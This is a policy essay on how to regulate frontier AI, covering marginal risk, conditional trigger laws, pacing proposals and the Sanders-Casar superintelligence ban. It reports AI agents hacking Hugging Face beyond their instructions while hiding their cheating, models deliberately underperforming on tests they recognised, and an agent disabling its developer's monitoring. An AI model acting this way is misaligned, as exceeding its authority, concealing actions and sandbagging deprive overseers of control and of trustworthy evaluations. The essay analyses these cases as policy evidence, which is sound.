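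A more serious difficulty is that marginal risk can be hard to define or measure. Comparing a model with a search engine works when a person misuses the model, but less well when an AI agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, since search engines do not do this. Tests can also mislead. In the hospital example, researchers might find that each attacker succeeds no more often with the model than without it, yet break-ins would still rise if the model enabled many more people to try. Findings about today's model may also be a poor guide to next year's. Casper and colleagues concede that any forecast of future marginal risk will be partly speculative.

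SB 1047 also had a marginal-risk test, since its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should bear the burden of proof. The bill required a developer to assess its model's dangers before releasing it, while Casado's rule requires the government to understand the danger before it regulates.

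The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, puts this burden on the government most explicitly in *Rules for Robots*. It adapts four steps from federal rulemaking: demonstrate that a problem exists, define the desired outcome, list the alternatives and rank them. The problem must be substantial and usually systemic, not just a few isolated cases. This is a sensible test for biased facial recognition, because a regulator can count the errors. A disaster that has never happened can pass the test only if the regulator accepts predictions as evidence. The institute allows that existential risks may need more aggressive solutions, but only once someone has shown that the danger is large enough.

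Some sceptics also doubt laws that only gather information. Adam Thierer, by then at the R Street Institute, said that sweeping disclosure rules can burden companies and still "not produce information that's all that useful", as Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports. He preferred reports on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities, and warned that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, replied that a company that had learned from reported incidents could use its records in court to show that it had acted reasonably. Their positions overlap, because she would make reporting compulsory only for severe events and voluntary for near misses.

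### Resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a newer argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are.

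Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to overcome every obstacle. They put many AI chief executives in this camp, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe. The other treats existing institutions as fixed and wants the technology to adapt to them. In medicine, for example, some people predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and others answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make drug testing faster.

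Applied to law, this view gives priority to institutional reform and resilience. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whichever system caused it. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to rely on making the models themselves safe or on keeping them out of the wrong hands. The 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues had suggested measures to build resilience, such as making computer systems more secure against attackers who use AI. Lofgren and Eshoo's controls on the physical tools for making weapons would have a similar effect.

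Legislators can adopt resilience measures without defining a frontier model or predicting what the next one will do. The measures would also be useful if AI progress stalled, because there are already hackers and people who want to poison others. This is the best reason to put resilience before restrictions on developers, and it resembles the argument for building government capacity early.

Resilience is much less clearly a reason to wait. Hospitals and power companies can take years to secure their networks, so a government that wants them to be ready must pass laws and spend money well before the danger arrives. Slow adoption also gives little protection against some harms. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had adopted the models. Society may also have no good defence against some threats. Wiener's letter quotes the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt,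 who expected advanced models to become able to create new pathogens and said, "today we cannot defend against those things".

The argument also depends on how soon AI can automate AI research, since a company can use its own inventions without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers but lags on long, open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly as an early warning. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, the case for expecting a gradual transition will be weaker.

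### Newcomers and large firms

A law written for today's largest developers may also protect them from competition. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that SB 1047 could entrench the large AI companies. Its supporters said that only a few firms would have to comply, but the two members warned that those firms could then influence the regulator. Economists use the term regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made this charge against a plan for frontier AI legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published that November.

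OpenAI's changes of position have made people more suspicious. It opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it warned Newsom about the burden of state rules on small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." In August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face hack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It said the law should require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told him that similar costs could become a "moat" around established companies, but added that the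 safeguards might still be necessary.

Whether a safety law creates such a moat depends on its thresholds. Wiener pointed out that SB 1047's $100 million minimum excluded start-ups, and SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A newcomer below those limits would gain an advantage over OpenAI, at least until it grew. A moat could still form if legislators later extend the same duties to smaller firms, or if frontier training becomes so expensive that every serious competitor crosses the threshold before it has much income. A revenue threshold handles the second problem better than a compute threshold.

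The positions that companies took on SB 1047 are also hard to explain as simple regulatory capture. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, though they would have had a reason to support it if they had expected it to shut out their rivals. A large company can also gain influence by shaping what the law covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI defined the incidents to monitor narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would exclude an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems. Legislators can guard against this kind of influence by asking people outside the industry to write the definitions, but waiting would not prevent it, because companies will lobby over a later law too.

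### States and Congress

Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that California should leave the matter to the federal government. A Californian restriction on publishing a model's weights would achieve little if someone could publish them in another state, and only the federal government can negotiate with other countries. These are good arguments for a federal law, but they are arguments against a state law only if Congress will act.

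Wiener doubted that Congress would act. He wrote that, apart from a ban on TikTok, it had passed no major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks. He added that SB 1047 would apply to any developer that did business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving away. After the veto, Lofgren said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance". More than two years later, the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, so Wiener's forecast has proved more accurate.

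SB 1047 would also have left Congress free to act, because the bill said it would not apply where federal law took precedence over it. OpenAI now favours a similar approach it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become the model for a national standard. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI said this seems much like normal federalism.

The fight over preemption has continued since the Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on state enforcement in 2025. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that would override state laws for three years. The bill would apply to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so it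 would probably override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, the federal government would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it.

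The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked in August, while the Trump administration was still trying to stop states from acting alone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. It contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

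The terms of any preemption matter a great deal to people who want more evidence before they regulate. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and a freeze that put no federal duties in their place would stop them just as companies had to start filing reports. The audits Obernolte and Trahan propose would replace some of that information, but only for four companies.

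## The case for law that takes effect when a threshold is crossed

Most people who want to wait for evidence before regulating AI strictly agree that some evidence would change their minds. In a conditional law, a legislature writes down now what that evidence would be and what the government will do when it appears. The strict rules have no effect until then. Someone who expects dangerous AI next year and someone who thinks it is decades away can both vote for the same bill, because the sceptic expects it to impose almost no burden.

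In the earlier invented example, the strict rule would cost 120 over four quiet years if it applied from the start, but only 8 if it stayed dormant while a small standby office watched for danger. The saving depends on the office noticing the danger in time, and the two voters still have to agree on what it should watch for.

### Writing the response in advance

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, a commentary in the online digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Skladany proposes that legislators pass a set of laws now, most of them dormant. Some would come in pairs. One law would raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich if AI destroyed jobs, while another would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies if employment grew instead. Other rules would use a sliding scale, with taxes on the wealthy rising automatically with inequality. A trigger, by contrast, would put a rule into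 effect all at once. For example, once models reached a set benchmark, developers could no longer train them on research into people's psychological weaknesses. Skladany also proposes that legislators consider writing some bans in advance, such as a limit on connecting AI that designs new biological agents to robots that can make them.

Skladany expects three benefits. Governments could act before a problem grew too large to control, legislators would have to think through several futures instead of putting the subject off, and companies would know in advance which rules they would face. The third benefit is the least certain, because legislators could change the rules at any time, which Skladany also counts as an advantage. The number of possible futures is another difficulty. Ten yes-or-no questions about AI have 1,024 combinations of answers, so legislators can prepare for every combination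 only if the right response to one answer rarely depends on the others.

Laws of this kind have worked for simpler problems. Since 1970, a United States programme has extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes set levels. Officials already collected the figures, and nobody has to establish why people lost their jobs. A law that responded only to jobs lost because of AI would need someone to decide which losses AI had caused.

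### A specimen clause

A conditional law needs a trigger, a body to measure it, a consequence, a route of appeal and an expiry date. The invented clause below deals with the danger that AI systems will speed up their own development.

1. This section applies to any frontier model that completes at least 50 of the 100 AI research tasks in the Schedule without human help.
2. An evaluator assigned by the Office shall test each frontier model once, before its developer uses it for research. The developer shall pay for the test but may not choose the evaluator.
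3. For 90 days after a model reaches the threshold, its developer may not use it to develop a more capable model.
4. The developer may appeal to an independent panel within 10 days. The panel shall decide within 30 days, and the waiting period shall continue in the meantime.
5. The Office shall replace the tasks every year. This section expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

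The legislature could have chosen training compute as the trigger, as existing statutes do. Compute is easier to measure than ability, but Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that much recent progress has come from later stages of training and from giving models more computing power while they answer. A compute trigger could miss those gains. For public bodies that use AI, Xavier recommends triggers that automatically start independent review or suspension when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear.

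The rule that an appeal does not suspend the waiting period is important because every developer would otherwise have a reason to file one. The expiry date has a drawback, because opponents could end the law by doing nothing.

### If-then commitments

AI companies tried a private version of this first. Holden Karnofsky described it in a 2024 paper on "if-then commitments" for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A company promises to have a particular safeguard in place if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. In the example Skladany quotes, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that consumers could not easily get that help.

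Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted policies of this kind, but some of the promises became weaker. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

Competition helps explain this. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Skladany objects that if-then commitments do not bind every developer, carry no penalties and leave each company to decide what is safe enough. A statute could fix all three problems, but it would not make the dangerous ability any easier to measure.

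### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive outlined a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026 (Amodei 2026). He opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he thinks developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. Some of his plan would apply to every frontier model from the start. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.

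Other parts would apply only if a model presented an "unacceptable risk to the public". The government could then block its training, internal use or release, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. His phrase is about as vague as the "unreasonable risk" in SB 1047, but an agency could tell a developer what the phrase meant before the model's release.

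Amodei also proposes a waiting period, which the specimen clause imitates. A developer could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Companies already use AI for smaller parts of this work, so a ban on all of it would forbid routine programming. With a waiting period, lawmakers don't have to list which uses are dangerous, but somebody still has to decide when an improvement is "significant".

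The delay might be modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would postpone AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain and recommends a longer wait. They also overstate the delay under Amodei's plan, which would cover only significantly more capable models.

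The plan would leave states free to go further in most areas, unlike the draft federal bill that would override state laws for three years. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also says that a company that obeys the law should still be open to lawsuits for harm it caused through carelessness. A developer that passed every test would therefore still have a financial reason to look for dangers the tests had missed.

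### Limits measured by perplexity

On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman pointed to perplexity as a way to measure progress, an idea OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested eight days earlier.

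Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to guess the next fragment of a word. If it gave the correct fragment a probability of *p*, its loss on that guess is −log *p*, so a confident correct guess has a loss near zero. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss over a long text that the model has not seen.

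The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests its models on private code kept out of their training. Their loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. This is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, where a perplexity of 2.1 means that a model is as unsure as someone choosing among 2.1 equally likely fragments.

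A legislature might like pretraining loss as a measure because it is a single number, is available early, and does not depend on an official's choice of tasks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. In his figures, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss near 0.904. A limit on loss alone would therefore treat them the same, although GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of overall capability and o1 scores 142.5.

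Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game, because companies would want their models to look worse than they are. A developer might, for instance, leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. Even if companies report honestly, their figures are hard to compare because each company tests on its own private code. Third, Kaplan argues that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path".

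Pachocki suggested combining loss with other measurements, so these objections apply most strongly to a limit on loss alone. The lack of outside enforcement is a more basic weakness. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan wants evaluators inside the companies. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the OpenAI essay, Downes (2026) calls the essay's two principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies would stop until their safeguards improved, but a company that judges its own safeguards can always decide they are good enough.

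### Who decides

An outside evaluator may not be able to give a clear answer either. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which is close to what the specimen clause is meant to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that its staff had a high level of access and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

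A government body could have a legal right to see such evidence, but it would face the same uncertainty. The outcome would then depend on where the law places the burden of proof. Unclear evidence would let a developer continue if the body had to show that the model is dangerous, but not if the developer had to stop until it showed that the model is safe. People who disagreed about the burden of proof in SB 1047 would disagree about this too.

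Westover (2026) warns in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that putting the burden on developers might not help. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would rely on loose judgement while under heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Lifland agrees that disputed judgements are unavoidable but still wants the government to be able to block a model, because the alternative is to trust each company to weigh the public's risk against its own profit.

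Legislators can at least keep companies from choosing lenient evaluators. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, according to The Decoder. Legislators can also require officials to explain their decisions. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows a method from banking, where regulators consult a published figure on how fast credit is growing before they decide how much capital banks must hold. They may depart from the level the figure implies, but they have to address it in public. An AI regulator with this kind of discretion could correct for a flawed test, and the duty to explain itself publicly would make it harder to ignore a sound one.

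### Staying just below the threshold

A sharp threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Under the specimen clause, a model that completes 50 tasks faces a 90-day wait, while one that completes 49 faces none. A model could also avoid the wait by chance, since one that completes 55% of such tasks on average would score below 50 on about 13% of tests. If its developer could submit three slightly different versions and keep the lowest score, the chance of avoiding the wait would rise to about 35%, assuming independent results. The clause therefore allows only one test.

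A sliding scale would reduce the temptation. Suppose the developer had to wait two days for every task above 30. A score of 49 would then mean a wait of 38 days and a score of 50 would mean 40, so hiding one task would shorten the wait by only two days. Mehta recommends a mixture, in which safeguards normally rise with recent trends in AI capability but officials can tighten them at once if a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

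Mehta would base the safeguards partly on a formula, C × A × R. C is the training compute, A is how independently the model can act and R is how many people and systems it can reach, with A and R each between 0 and 1. For a model trained with 10^26 operations that scores 0.8 for independence and 0.5 for reach, the result is 4 × 10^25. If its developer cuts it off from almost everything, so that R falls to 0.01, the result drops to 8 × 10^23, although the model is just as capable. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of R for very capable models and recalculates the result whenever a model's reach changes. These corrections are sensible, but they show how much the result depends on numbers that officials have to estimate.

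A test may understate a model's abilities even if the developer does not cheat. Mehta cites research in which frontier models deliberately did badly on tests they recognised. The specimen clause does not guard against this, because it relies on the model doing its best.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, avoid the problem by measuring how a company uses its computing power instead of testing its model. Developers would disclose how they divide their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and the government would cap the share used to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year. A model cannot hide its developer's use of computing power by failing a test. But the developer could still describe capabilities research as safety research, and the two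 often overlap, so auditors would have to understand the research as well as check how much computing power it uses.

### Stopping in time

Westover objects more broadly that a trigger may stop developers too late, and compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A company can also be dangerous before it reaches the threshold, because someone could steal its methods and use them to build a harmful model elsewhere.

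Setting the threshold lower would give officials time to act before models become dangerous. If models' abilities doubled every four months and officials took four months to test a model and act, the threshold would have to be half the dangerous level. But a lower threshold applies to more harmless models and takes effect when there is less evidence of danger. People who wanted to wait for evidence will object to it for the same reasons they objected to acting now. Conditional law therefore reduces the dispute over timing but does not end it, because much of it becomes a dispute over where to set the threshold.

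Westover would rather slow down now, for example by barring companies from doing AI research with models less than six months old. One reason is that other companies and countries find it hard to believe a promise to stop later. This argument is stronger against company pledges than against statutes, which courts can enforce.

### Will the legislature let it happen?

A legislature can cancel a trigger it has written. In 1997 the US Congress passed a formula that automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors when spending ran above a target. Doctors took a cut of about 5% in 2002. Congress blocked every later cut and abolished the formula in 2015. The EU similarly delayed its deadlines for high-risk AI systems, although the trigger there was only a date. Regulators can also reverse their own rules. Mehta notes that the United States tightened its rules for designating financial institutions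 as systemically important in 2023, and that officials proposed to undo part of the change in 2026.

Extended unemployment benefits have lasted much longer than the Medicare formula, probably because their trigger gives people money instead of taking it from an organised profession. A trigger for frontier AI would be more like the Medicare formula, because it would impose losses on a few rich companies just when they had a valuable new model to use. A wait of 60 to 90 days is more likely to survive their opposition than an open-ended ban, since they would lose less by accepting it.

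Once a conditional law is in force, though, its opponents have to pass another law to stop it. In the United States that normally requires the approval of both houses of Congress and the president, so the political deadlock that has held back federal AI legislation would protect the conditional law. But Congress has to pass that law first. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that some Republicans might cooperate. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

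Supporters can prepare before they have the votes to pass such a law. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI down eventually, and warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one. An agency could start by running the tests in the specimen clause for a year without imposing a waiting period. Legislators would then know how many models would have crossed the threshold, and how often two evaluators disagreed, before they voted on the waiting period.

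## The case for prohibiting the most advanced systems in advance

Most safety law assumes that people can recover from a failure and change the rules afterwards. Aviation regulators, for example, rewrite their rules after a crash. A framework law for AI would work similarly, with officials collecting incident reports and tightening the rules in response. Supporters of a ban think this approach would fail for superintelligence. If an AI system far more capable than people escaped human control, it might be impossible to stop the system or repair the damage, so tightening the rules afterwards would be too late. They conclude that the law should forbid such a system until somebody shows that it is safe.

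### Failures nobody can correct

The strength of this argument depends on how likely a serious failure is to be irreversible. Suppose a regulator has to study ten serious incidents before it knows how to prevent them, and each has a 5% chance of being irreversible. The chance that at least one of the ten is irreversible is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the chance per incident is only 0.1%, the total falls to about 1%. Nobody knows the real figure, and past incidents are a poor guide to it because people can study only the ones they survived.

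The calculation also depends on early incidents being as dangerous as later ones. If mild failures usually come first, a regulator can learn from them at little risk. The Hugging Face hack, which Sanders mentioned when he announced his proposal for a ban, was fairly mild. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The hack warned governments while doing fairly little harm, which favours learning from incidents, but the agents' attempts to hide what they did suggest that governments cannot count on noticing the next incident.

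There may also be too little time between a warning and a disaster. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how this could happen. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. Because companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, automating the research could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and these systems would then help build better successors. Years of progress might take months. A regulator that needed a year to investigate an incident would then be writing rules for systems that developers had already replaced.

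This acceleration is far from certain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a version in which computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed. For the acceleration to sustain itself, AI systems must become able to do a larger share of research tasks and to do more research with the same computing power. Tadepalli estimates that the first kind of progress is probably fast enough, while the second is on a "knife-edge". A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. That figure is high enough that a government should not assume it will have years to respond, although it is not the chance of a catastrophe, since people might keep control of AI that improves very quickly.

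### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill to halt construction of AI data centres, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), quotes the statement and a 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

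The 2023 letter asked for a pause of a minimum length, whereas the 2025 statement asks for a ban that lasts until its conditions are met. This is conditional law in reverse, since developers could not begin building superintelligence until there was evidence of safety, and the ban would stay in place if the evidence remained unclear.

The two conditions also cover different questions. Scientists can judge whether a system is likely to remain under control, but they have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should accept the remaining risk, or whether people want superintelligence at all. The second condition leaves those decisions to the public. Neither condition specifies how to measure agreement, so a legislature that adopted them would have to decide, for instance, whether there is still a consensus if a tenth of the experts dissent.

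It may also be hard to show that a system is safe if nobody is allowed to build it. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but it can first make the drug and test it on volunteers. A ban on developing superintelligence would forbid the equivalent of those tests. Scientists would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, which might behave differently.

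A ban makes an eventual disaster less likely only if research on weaker systems succeeds. Suppose building superintelligence today would carry a 10% chance of permanent disaster, and each year of research lowers that chance by one percentage point. Five years of prohibition would halve it. If scientists learned nothing useful from the research, the ban would delay the danger without reducing it, along with any cures or other benefits that superintelligence might bring.

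### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence because it sets no conditions for lifting the ban, although a later Congress could repeal it.

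Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill has two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or in most fields. The second covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary of the proposal by Sanders and Casar, also included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording could have covered an AI system about as good as an ordinary professional at many jobs, which is far short of superintelligence.

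The bill also bans any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, and a single one is enough. They include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
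- modify its own functions

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even for use inside a company. The ban on possession matters because many people have downloaded the weights of AI models to their own computers. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

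The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

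Tying the pause to the department's readiness would make AI companies want the department to hire and write rules quickly, because they would lose years of development if it ran late. By contrast, when CISA's rule on cyber incidents ran late, the companies it would cover gained extra years without a reporting duty. But AI companies could not control how long the department took, and if Congress refused to fund it, a temporary pause could last indefinitely.

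Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Sanders and Casar could reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats might hold majorities, but President Trump has opposed what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support does not show how many of their colleagues share these concerns.

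### A narrower ban on self-improvement

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. The next day, Casar posted on X calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" to enact it and said some Republicans might support the bill. Ro Khanna, who had signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047, was already planning a similar bill. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Khanna's bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

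When an interviewer asked Casar how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that the larger bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The bill instead bans systems capable of automating AI research. A narrower law could ban an activity, such as letting AI systems design and train their successors without meaningful human involvement. Companies could then still sell a model that writes excellent code, provided they did not use it in that way.

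Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, doubts that an intelligence explosion is near but supports a ban on fully closed-loop AI self-improvement. He expects people to remain necessary for work that is hard to specify, even if AI can do every well-defined research task. He thinks this reliance on people helps them stay in control, and that closed-loop self-improvement could end it. He considers such self-improvement a more important and tractable target for regulation than superintelligence, compute thresholds or harm thresholds.

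A ban based on Narayanan's argument would target an activity that lawmakers can describe more easily than superintelligence. It would still be difficult to enforce because the activity happens inside companies. A developer could also get around it by keeping a person in the process who approved everything without understanding it.

### Systems already in use

Reason's main objection to the Sanders-Casar bill is that the bill's list of precursor traits already covers today's AI. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. The bill would ban a model that automates research even if people disagree about whether it "greatly" accelerates research, which is also on the list. By the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built.

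Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. His first statement describes the compute threshold fairly, since it would spare smaller models. It does not answer the objection, because the bill would make a system of any size illegal if it had one of the six traits.

A supporter of the bill could reply that this is the right place to draw the line. If present models already have abilities that could lead to superintelligence, waiting for superintelligence itself would defeat the purpose of a precaution. But people use these models for ordinary work, which the bill would immediately and severely disrupt, and its supporters would have to justify that too. Congress could instead apply the ban only once a trait reached a measured level, but this threshold would have the usual problems of testing and timing.

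Reason also objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. This objection is less persuasive, because governments restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens because of what they could do. The comparison is weaker for a trait such as deceiving humans, which can describe a model that bluffs in a card game as well as one that hides an attack. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so how a court interpreted the bill's wording would matter a great deal to developers.

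### Development abroad

An American ban would not stop a developer in another country. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for a federal AI agency since 2023, objects partly for this reason in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He thinks a pause of perhaps several years may be necessary, but that a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. Trump regards AI as a race with China and has said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

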